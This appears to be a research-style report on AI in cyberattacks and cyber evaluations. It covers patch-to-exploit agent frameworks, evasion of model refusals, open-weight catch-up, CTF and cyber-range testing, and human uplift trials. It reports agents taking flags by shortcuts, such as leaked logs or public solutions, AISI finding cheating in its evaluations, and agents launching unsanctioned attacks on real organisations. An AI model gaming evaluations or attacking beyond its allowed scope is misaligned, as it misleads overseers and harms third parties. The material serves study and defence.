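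Google said only that it may have prevented the attack, although The Next Web reported that it had. Google says the group has a strong record of mass exploitation, which makes the plan credible. The exploit was ready for use, but it has no known victims.

Google also described APT45, a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to go through CVEs one by one and check whether proofs of concept worked. Published proofs of concept often fail, or work on only one version of a program, so finding the ones that work is useful but dull. If a person needed two hours for each and there were 3,000 to check, the job would take about three years of full-time work. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. It didn't report how many attacks resulted.

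Other attackers used material that defenders had published. Some experimented with a Claude Code plug-in built from more than 85,000 vulnerability cases that a Chinese bug-bounty platform collected between 2010 and 2016. A suspected Chinese group used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. It used one of the frameworks to find and confirm vulnerabilities.

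### From patch to attack without a person

By September, agents were running larger parts of real operations. CyberInsider describes a criminal who used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, from The National CIO Review, reports that the agents scanned for vulnerabilities, fixed problems as they came up and changed network addresses without constant human input. Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

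Two months later, Google found a framework called exploit_agent on a server left exposed to the internet. When the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, the framework compared the code before and after, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. It could use several leading commercial models as well as models running on the operator's own hardware.

The server also held data stolen from victims. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The stolen data is good evidence of real break-ins, but it doesn't show how many relied on AI-written exploits, because the server also held password-guessing scripts that could have been used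 instead.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes tools that are faster but less stealthy. An agent that tries things without restraint leaves many traces, which for now makes its attacks easier to detect. Companies with security teams can take advantage of this, but owners of small websites may never look at their logs.

Whether this was the first autonomous attack depends on the definition. In September, Anthropic had already reported that attackers used Claude for reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft, which The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) calls autonomous operations. Google's announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes a Google product for defending against such attacks. Because exploit_agent worked from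 patches, it isn't an example of an agent finding a zero-day and using it on a live target without help.

Attacks on PaperCut's print-management software show how little time defenders may have to install a patch. Attackers were already combining two flaws in the software as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, tracked another campaign that began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. The campaign's exploits probably also came from language models. In one case, the attackers went from their first foothold to control of the whole network within minutes.

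Defenders were faster than that second group of attackers, but the victims were still exposed. The PHP emergency had similar results. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports signs of AI agents in a break-in at a European government body, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports targets in four countries.

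### Why defenders might come out ahead

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thinks the evidence so far suggests that leading models are more likely to help people strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do (quoted in Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic also expect defenders to gain more in the long run, and compare models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers. But they warn that attackers could gain more in the short term.

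A software maker has the source code, the design documents and the developers who remember why the product works the way it does. It knows, for example, that guests may add photos to its digital picture frame but not delete them. An attacker has to work this out from the product. This advantage is smaller than it used to be, because strong models do almost as well on decompiled code as on source code. It doesn't exist for open-source software.

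Defenders can also search code before its release, which attackers can't do. If the frame's maker had run an agent on the caption-editing code before shipping it, the maker could have added the length check that afternoon. No customer would have needed an update, and no attacker could have compared the old and new versions, because the flawed version would never have been released.

The same search helps defenders less when the software is already in use, because every fix shows attackers where to look. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, suggests in Greig (2026), *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, that attackers may find it easier to study patches with AI than to hunt for zero-days. This doesn't really contradict Garrity, who was comparing the two sides' chances of finding a flaw first, because an attacker who studies patches doesn't need to find the flaw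 first.

Another argument that defenders gain more is that old code contains a limited number of flaws. If a fix is correct and people install it, the flaw is gone for good and attackers have fewer left to find. Google uses one agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them.

However, developers keep adding code. In a hypothetical example, a program starts with 200 flaws that a model could find. Each month, defenders remove 10% of the remaining flaws, and then developers add either five or ten new ones.

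| New flaws each month | After 6 months | After 12 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 130 | 92 | 50 |
| 10 | 153 | 128 | 100 |

The total number of flaws falls quickly at first, then levels off once defenders remove flaws as fast as developers add them. If AI helps developers write twice as much code of the same quality, the program ends up with twice as many flaws. But if defenders check new code before release, they reduce the number of new flaws, which matters more in the long run than how many the program had at the start.

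Some of the new code is AI software, which Google Threat Intelligence Group considers a primary target. VulnCheck found that attackers had already exploited flaws in model-building tools, AI gateways and agents.

### Why one flaw may be enough

An attacker may need to find only one flaw. In another invented example, a product has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker's agent has a 30% chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the maker removes 18 of the flaws, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls only by about half, to 51%.

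This argument is weaker when an attack needs more than one flaw. If the attacker needs any two, the chance falls from about 99% to 9%. Not every pair of real flaws can be combined, but the example shows why defenders want several barriers. An attacker who takes over a browser tab still has to get out of the browser, and the criminals with the two-factor bypass still needed passwords. Fixing some but not all flaws therefore helps a well-protected browser much more than a web page whose only protection is a login form.

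Attackers can also rely on slow updates, and some devices never get any. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, argues in its newsletter *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* that the next generation of models may exploit flaws faster than security teams can install patches. This is more plausible for the picture frame than for a web browser, which usually updates itself.

Many of the flaws that attackers exploit are in products that somebody usually has to update manually, and many owners of these products have no security staff. Of nearly 500 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 163 were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites. Another 68 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. Operating systems, which often update automatically, accounted for only 44.

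John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and at larger scale. If so, defenders could gain more from automatic updates and from replacing unsupported devices than from a better way to find zero-days.

### One in a hundred

According to VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. These figures are the best available evidence on fears that AI-found flaws would set off a wave of attacks.

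With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so AI-found flaws could be somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous than others. The similarity is still a little surprising, because Mascellino reported that the AI-found flaws in Google's data allow remote code execution about twice as often as other flaws.

The known exploitation rate for Project Glasswing's published vulnerabilities was close to the usual one. By then, 126 of the project's findings had become published CVEs, and VulnCheck knew of one that attackers had exploited, or 0.8%. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings in total, but including them all would make the rate misleadingly low. The unpublished findings were mostly secret, so an attacker could have used them only by finding the same flaws independently.

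The 1.3% figure is also limited to flaws that somebody, usually a defender, found with AI and made public, so it doesn't measure whether attackers benefit from AI. It could stay at 1.3% even if attackers were using AI in every attack. A flaw that a person finds by hand counts as an ordinary one, even if exploit_agent then attacks it. A zero-day that criminals find with a model doesn't appear in the figures at all if nobody catches them.

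In November, VulnCheck put the share of all 2026's vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited near 1.4%, much the same as before, according to Clubic. That may sound as if nothing has changed, but a steady share of a larger total is a larger number:

| | Vulnerabilities recorded | Share exploited | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year like 2025 | 50,000 | 1.4% | 700 |
| A year like 2026 | 100,000 | 1.4% | 1,400 |

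These are round numbers, but the actual total for 2026 had more than doubled by mid-November. A security team now has to find and fix about twice as many dangerous flaws among twice as many harmless ones, though each organisation only has to deal with flaws in the software it uses.

The share for 2026 is also likely to rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit flaws published late in the year. In the first half of the year, the median exploited flaw joined VulnCheck's list 80 days after publication, so a count in mid-November misses many attacks on flaws from the autumn.

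Another VulnCheck figure supports Garrity's view better than either percentage does. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, about as many as before, even though many more were published. The share exploited that quickly therefore fell, so up to June attackers were not keeping up with the growth in disclosures. The PaperCut campaign, the PHP attacks and the discovery of exploit_agent all came later.

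Google's counts of exploited vulnerabilities suggest faster growth, with the monthly average rising by about two-thirds, from 10.6 in 2025 to 17.6 in the first eight months of 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth at almost 100%, possibly because it uses a different comparison period.

VulnCheck listed more than three times as many exploited flaws in six months as Google did in eight, so the two companies clearly count different things. A flaw can get onto one list because a company saw an attack on a customer, and onto another because a researcher's decoy server recorded an attempt. In its review of zero-days in 2025, Google acknowledges that its count covers the exploitation it tracks, which may not be all that occurs. It is safer to compare each company's figures with its own earlier ones than with the other's.

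Neither list records whether the attackers used AI. Some of the growth could come from more disclosures, more attackers or better detection. AI helped with some observed attacks, and the totals show that attackers are exploiting more flaws, but nobody has yet measured how much of the growth AI caused.

### Who gets the strongest models

AI developers can try to favour defenders by giving them access to a model first. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. This gave the partners several months to search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers had anything as good.

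A head start helps defenders only if it lasts longer than it takes to fix the flaw. The PHP fix took 71 days from the first report of a working attack, so a six-month head start would have left website owners about 16 weeks to install it. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported through Glasswing were still unpatched nearly seven months after the project began.

The choice of organisations also matters. Microsoft and Cisco can use a powerful model on their own products and have staff to deal with the results. A maker of cheap digital picture frames probably hasn't been selected, although its customers may need the help more. In October, Anthropic extended help to open-source projects through a free scanning service, but closed-source projects don't benefit from it.

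A cruder way to restrict access is to train a model to refuse requests for exploits, as OpenAI did with the standard version of GPT-6 Astra. This may discourage casual attackers, but defenders often need the same help to test a patch, prove that a flaw is serious or study malware.

Attackers are often better placed than defenders to get around a model's refusal. They can lie about who they are. Google saw one group looking for flaws in router software tell Gemini to act as a security expert. They can also switch models. Because exploit_agent had several available, a refusal from one need not have stopped an attack. An employee who can use only the one model their company has approved can't switch.

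Some attackers don't use accounts in their own names. In its May report, Google described a trade in anonymous access to premium models. The sellers register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and replace accounts as providers close them.

With verified access, a provider checks who a customer is and then allows work that it would otherwise refuse. PHP's security team uses a restricted OpenAI tool on this basis. Verified access lets defenders work with fewer interruptions, but the provider has to decide who counts as a defender. A security company can show contracts and a business address. A volunteer who maintains an important library at weekends may have neither, and a beginner looking for a first vulnerability has even less to show. Verified accounts would also be worth more to thieves than ordinary accounts.

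Even an imperfect restriction lets the provider monitor use of the model and disable accounts. Much of what outsiders know about attackers' use of AI comes from Google and Anthropic monitoring their own services. The companies can't do this when attackers run models on their own computers.

### Four to seven months behind

Open-weight models limit how long any restriction can protect people. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't cut off their access or see their prompts, and the user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months.

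If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026. But the lag can differ greatly between skills. On ExploitBench in May, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came much closer to Mythos Preview at triggering flaws than at turning them into attacks.

In July 2026, the UK institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, published a joint assessment of that model's successor, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They compared Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests the skill at which its predecessor had been weakest. By October, Doria and colleagues had found that Kimi K3 was about as good as the best closed models at understanding two small compiled programs. Turning patches for closed-source software into attacks requires both skills.

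Attackers who use an open-weight model still need hardware to run it, and a large model needs far more computing power than a home computer has. A criminal group can rent servers or steal access to them, and a state can buy its own.

The lag also matters less for easier attacks. An attacker may need the best model to break out of a hardened browser, so keeping that model restricted could protect users for half a year. Comparing two versions of a web application to find the line that changed is much easier. exploit_agent's operator had already connected it to models running locally, and if one of those is good enough for the job, the best closed model's lead makes little difference to the attacker.

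## Testing what models can do without human help

Estimates such as the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models come from tests in which a model works alone. Evaluators mainly use three methods. Each capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge tests one or two skills. A time horizon summarises the results of many tasks as a single length of time. Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a long attack on a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses all three.

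### How agents get their flags

AISI sorts its CTF challenges by how much experience a person would need to solve them. It reports that models could do tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience in 2023, and started to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years in 2025.

A correct flag (the hidden text that solves a challenge) doesn't show how the agent got it. Suppose a challenge asks an agent to use an oversized caption to take over a digital picture frame, then read the flag from a protected file. If the challenge's author forgot to delete a log that also contains the flag, the agent can find it with a text search and get full marks.

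Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured how often such things happen. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, and allowed $3 of model use per attempt. Two judge models then read the record of each attempt to see whether the agent had attacked the target before the flag appeared. The 1,435 attempts produced 1,056 flags:

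| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By attacking the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Neither | 171 | 16.2% |

In 151 of the last 171 cases, the agent read something that exposed the flag. In another 17, the agent remembered the flag or looked it up. For example, Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the website it was supposed to attack, so it went to the contest organisers' public code repository and found both the solution and the flag. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to study, but it remarked that the challenge was well known, and it supplied the flag. Both got full marks, although neither could have solved its challenge as intended.

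The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31% on Cybench, where agents found the fewest flags, so a hard benchmark can still have a high unsupported share.

When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 percentage points, and the order of the models changed considerably. That rule seems too strict, because many reverse-engineering puzzles are meant to be solved by reading the program to work out the flag. The 16.2% is a fairer estimate of how much the scores were inflated, though it may be slightly high, because security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with about 87% of the verdicts that an agent hadn't shown an attack.

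Like the detours on ExploitGym, these shortcuts matter mainly to people who use the score to predict what a model will do to a new target. Private tests have similar problems. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### From success rates to a time horizon

The share of challenges a model solves depends on which challenges the evaluator picked. A time horizon gives the result on a human scale instead. For each task, AISI records how long a cybersecurity expert would need. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, since models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer. A common curve is

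```
P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log2 t)))
```

where P is the chance of success and t is the expert's time in minutes. The number a reflects how reliably the model does a one-minute task, and b is how quickly its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. To find the horizon, the evaluator chooses a success rate and solves for t:

```
ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b · log2 t

t = 2^((a − ln(P / (1 − P))) / b)
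```

Take a model with a = 4 and b = 1. At a 50% success rate, P / (1 − P) is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^4, or 16 minutes. At 80%, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39, which gives 2^2.61, or about 6 minutes. The same curve gives the model's chances on other tasks:

| Expert's time | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 4 minutes | 88% |
| 16 minutes | 50% |
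| 64 minutes | 12% |

A horizon therefore means little without its success rate. A model can also complete some tasks beyond its horizon, and this model still completes about one in eight of the hour-long tasks. Horizons measure how long an expert would need for a task, not how long the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it is estimated to complete 80% of tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

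### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, whether it used a 50% or an 80% success rate. The two doubling times should agree if b is about the same for old and new models, because the 80% horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024.

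The revision makes a large difference over a year. In that time, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes if it doubled every eight months (a factor of 2.8) and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months (a factor of 5.9).

The 4.7-month estimate didn't depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on ordinary software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

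Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

An evaluator can only fit the curve if the model sometimes fails. If it succeeds at every task up to 12 hours long, its horizon might be 20 hours or 200. AISI therefore couldn't tell how far the two models had exceeded the trend, or whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

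### Token limits and human timings

AISI had kept horizons measurable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the newest models it tested succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI explains that such limits made little difference to older models, which usually got stuck or lost track of the task long before reaching them. Newer models can do more with a larger budget.

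A fixed token limit also cuts off long tasks but not short ones, which makes the horizon look shorter than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) found that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person would need. A task ten times as long takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

With 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly guesswork, because the longest task AISI had described in May was 12 hours long.

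For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget of 50 million tokens. If the trend at the smaller budget was still a doubling every 4.7 months, the steeper trend would be a doubling every 2.9 months, or about a 17-fold increase a year. The doubling time depends on the token budget, so anyone who quotes one should also give the budget.

The scaffold also affects results, and AISI deliberately uses a simple one. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models' ability to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap between the models.

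Human times are uncertain as well. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only a few people attempted the six longest tasks. If the times for all tasks were double their true values, all the horizons would be doubled too, but the doubling time would still be right. Errors that affect only the long tasks would distort the doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon grows from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, there were only two doublings, or one every six months.

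### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI first adapted public CTF challenges, then started building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. In a range, an agent has to plan an attack, use what it learns on one computer to get into the next, and recover when something fails.

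The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with some access, nobody actively defends the network, and AISI has planted a route for the agent to find.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, which is 12 times the limit AISI used for its time horizons. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance.

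These ranges also test different skills from exploit benchmarks. According to the news site TechInformed, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack but couldn't use any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code. Attackers can get far into a weakly defended network with stolen passwords and known techniques, so a model may do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

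### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI didn't plant a way in.

The network has separate Windows systems for corporate, management and research computers, each with its own accounts and administrators. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the other defences: administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the computers automatically looks for attacks. Agents started on a separate attack machine with no login details. Their only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

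AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | |
| Median cost to solve | $168 | $429 | |

A fault in the computing infrastructure ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. Twelve successes in a row are impressive but don't prove that a model never fails, because a model that succeeds in 80% of runs would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

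Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work, which some coverage contrasted with that run, went into building the range, not attacking it. The median run used 73 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped it about 3% of the way through.

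The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Agents had never done original research like this in AISI's earlier ranges. Nobody had planted a route, so the models can't have succeeded just by recognising a standard puzzle.

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended, though. A mistake in the router's configuration let agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could contact protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. The result is therefore strong evidence of what Astra can do once it has a foothold, but much weaker evidence that it can gain that foothold. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

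AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including one that makes login secrets harder to steal, because they didn't work well on the simulated computers. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, which can give an attacker more ways in.

### With the safeguards off

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November with its cyber safeguards disabled. This is a sensible way to measure ability, since refusals hid what GPT-5.3-codex could do in Forescout's test.

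But it means the 12 successes don't show what a member of the public could do with the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and it vets people who want broader access for security work. The results are more relevant to those approved users and to anyone who steals one of their accounts or finds a reliable way around the model's refusals. The distinction hardly matters for an open-weight model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks when the British and American institutes tested it.

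AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI, one way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Irregular, which assessed GPT-6 Astra separately, found that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had much better security than The Last Ones, but its router was misconfigured and some of its protections were switched off.

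### Defenders, stealth and live targets

Zero Energy's security software worked automatically, but no person or AI was watching for an attack, so an agent could spend 15 hours testing ideas, many of them wrong, without being disconnected. A good security team might have noticed one of the early mistakes and stopped the attack. The simulation may be fairly realistic on this point for companies without such a team.

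In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics reports that the success rate of AI attackers in its tests fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, when an automated defender closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. The company develops security agents and has an interest in promoting automated defence. Judging the defence also requires knowing how much it disrupts legitimate users, because closing every port would stop every attack but also prevent everyone else from working.

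On Irregular's evasion challenges, which test stealth separately, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. On vulnerability research and exploitation, scores rose from 85% to 100%. Stealth therefore seems to have improved much less between these two models than the skills needed to score well on ranges. This fits accounts of real AI attacks leaving many traces. It also means that adding active defenders to a range could lower scores a lot.

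Evaluators can't test an agent by letting it attack a real company. AISI restricted internet access after agents made unsanctioned attacks on real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. AISI's Zero Energy agents had no internet access, so unlike a human attacker, they couldn't download tools or look up research.

AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve them. That is true on the range itself, but the models might do worse on a real network, which could have a security team, newer updates and a correctly configured router.

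### When the best models pass everything

Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected it to stay unsolved for much longer. Models had already done the same with ExploitBench and with the challenges RAND reused from its human trial. GPT-6 Astra also got 100% on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks.

Evaluators call such tests saturated. Passing one still shows that a model has at least the ability tested, but the results can't be used to rank the models that pass, and they can make progress seem to have stopped.

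Models with the same success rate can still differ in speed and cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer one was typically 2.8 times as fast and cost about 60% less. Those savings matter to an attacker with many targets, but they don't show whether the newer model could get into a network that the older one couldn't.

AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result doesn't extend the time-horizon trend. To extend it, AISI would need longer tasks and experts willing to spend days being timed on them. Evaluators also have to build tests for models that don't exist yet. Zero Energy took five months to build, and at the rate AISI estimated in February, the time horizon slightly more than doubles in that period. A range that is just hard enough when work starts will probably be too easy by the time it's ready.

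## Measuring how much people are accelerated

A model that can break into a simulated network by itself may save a security researcher a great deal of time or very little. Evaluators have to study people to find out which. The best method is a randomised trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without AI and compares their results.

Evaluators use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute has focused on harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, which involve no people. The word also implies an improvement, although a trial can find that AI made people slower.

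### Four kinds of gain

A trial can estimate at least four things. The completion rate is the share of people who finish a task. Time saved is the difference in hours spent on the same task with and without AI. Quality is how good the result is, such as how serious the flaws found are or whether a patch works. The fourth is whether AI leads people to attempt new tasks, like the fuzzing harness that Snyk's researcher had never thought worth setting up.

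These measures often give different results. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, someone who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten has done that task ten times faster, but they may not have needed the chart.

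Even a single experiment can give very different answers. These results all come from the 40 penetration testers whom Yu and colleagues studied for eight hours each:

| | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| High or critical findings per person | 9.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Distinct findings across the whole group | 104 | 62 | 1.7 |
| People with findings inside the internal network | 13 | 3 | 4.3 |

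The ratio for the whole group is the lowest, probably in part because people who used the same model tended to follow similar paths. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them high or critical. The first two rows matter most to a company that hires one tester, while the third matters more to one that runs a bug bounty with hundreds of researchers.

### When the average gets worse

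Time saved is easy to mismeasure if the average includes only people who finish. Suppose 50 people attempt a challenge without AI, and 10 of them finish in an average of 4 hours. With AI, the same 10 people finish in 2 hours, and 10 others who would have failed finish in 7. The average among finishers is now (10 × 2 + 10 × 7) ÷ 20, or 4.5 hours. AI seems to have slowed people down by half an hour, although 10 people halved their time, 10 more succeeded and nobody did worse.

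RAND's speed figures cover only people who finished a challenge, so they have this problem too.

If everyone had eight hours, one remedy is to include the people who didn't finish and record eight hours for each of them. The average is then 7.2 hours without AI and 6.6 with it, a saving of 36 minutes per person. The real saving is larger, because the 10 extra people who finished with AI would have needed more than eight hours without it.

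The time limit also affects the result. If everyone in the example takes exactly the average time for their group, the number of finishers is:

| Time limit | Finished without AI | Finished with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0 | 10 |
| 5 hours | 10 | 10 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 20 |

In a study with a five-hour limit, the completion rate would be the same with or without AI. Researchers should therefore set the same limit for both groups in advance and report how many people had finished by each hour.

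In a real trial, the two groups also contain different people, so researchers can't tell which AI users would have finished without it. They can estimate this by testing everyone's skill beforehand, pairing people with similar scores, and giving AI to one member of each pair. In the example, AI users in the strongest pairs would finish in 2 hours while their partners took 4, and in the next strongest pairs, 10 AI users would succeed where their partners failed. Yu and colleagues paired people mainly by experience, which is easier to find out than skill but predicts performance less accurately.

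Even a doubling of the completion rate is hard to establish with 50 people in each group. If AI had no effect, a gap as large as 10 people finishing in one group and 20 in the other would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that this probability be below 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same doubling at that threshold, a study would need nearly 140 people in each group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about their uplift studies, which had a median of 110 participants in total.

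*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that such studies describe how AI changes what people do instead of testing for statistical significance. These descriptions can be useful, as when chat logs showed contest participants pasting commands they had barely read. But a company can't use them to estimate how many more people would succeed at an attack if it released a model.

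### METR's two trials

People are also bad at judging their own gains. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

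That result is for early-2025 tools. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR (2026) considers even these figures unreliable, and thinks AI probably helped more than they show. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say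 how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's suspicion, since developers were most likely to hold back those tasks.

Trials of security experts probably face the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used language-model tools for that work in the past year. Experts assigned to a control group without AI would have to give up their normal way of working. There are also far fewer security experts than programmers.

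METR has considered running shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning fixed tasks so that participants can't withhold any. It could also assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole study, instead of task by task, but that would give people who dislike working without AI even more reason not to take part.

### Models that change, refuse or run out of time

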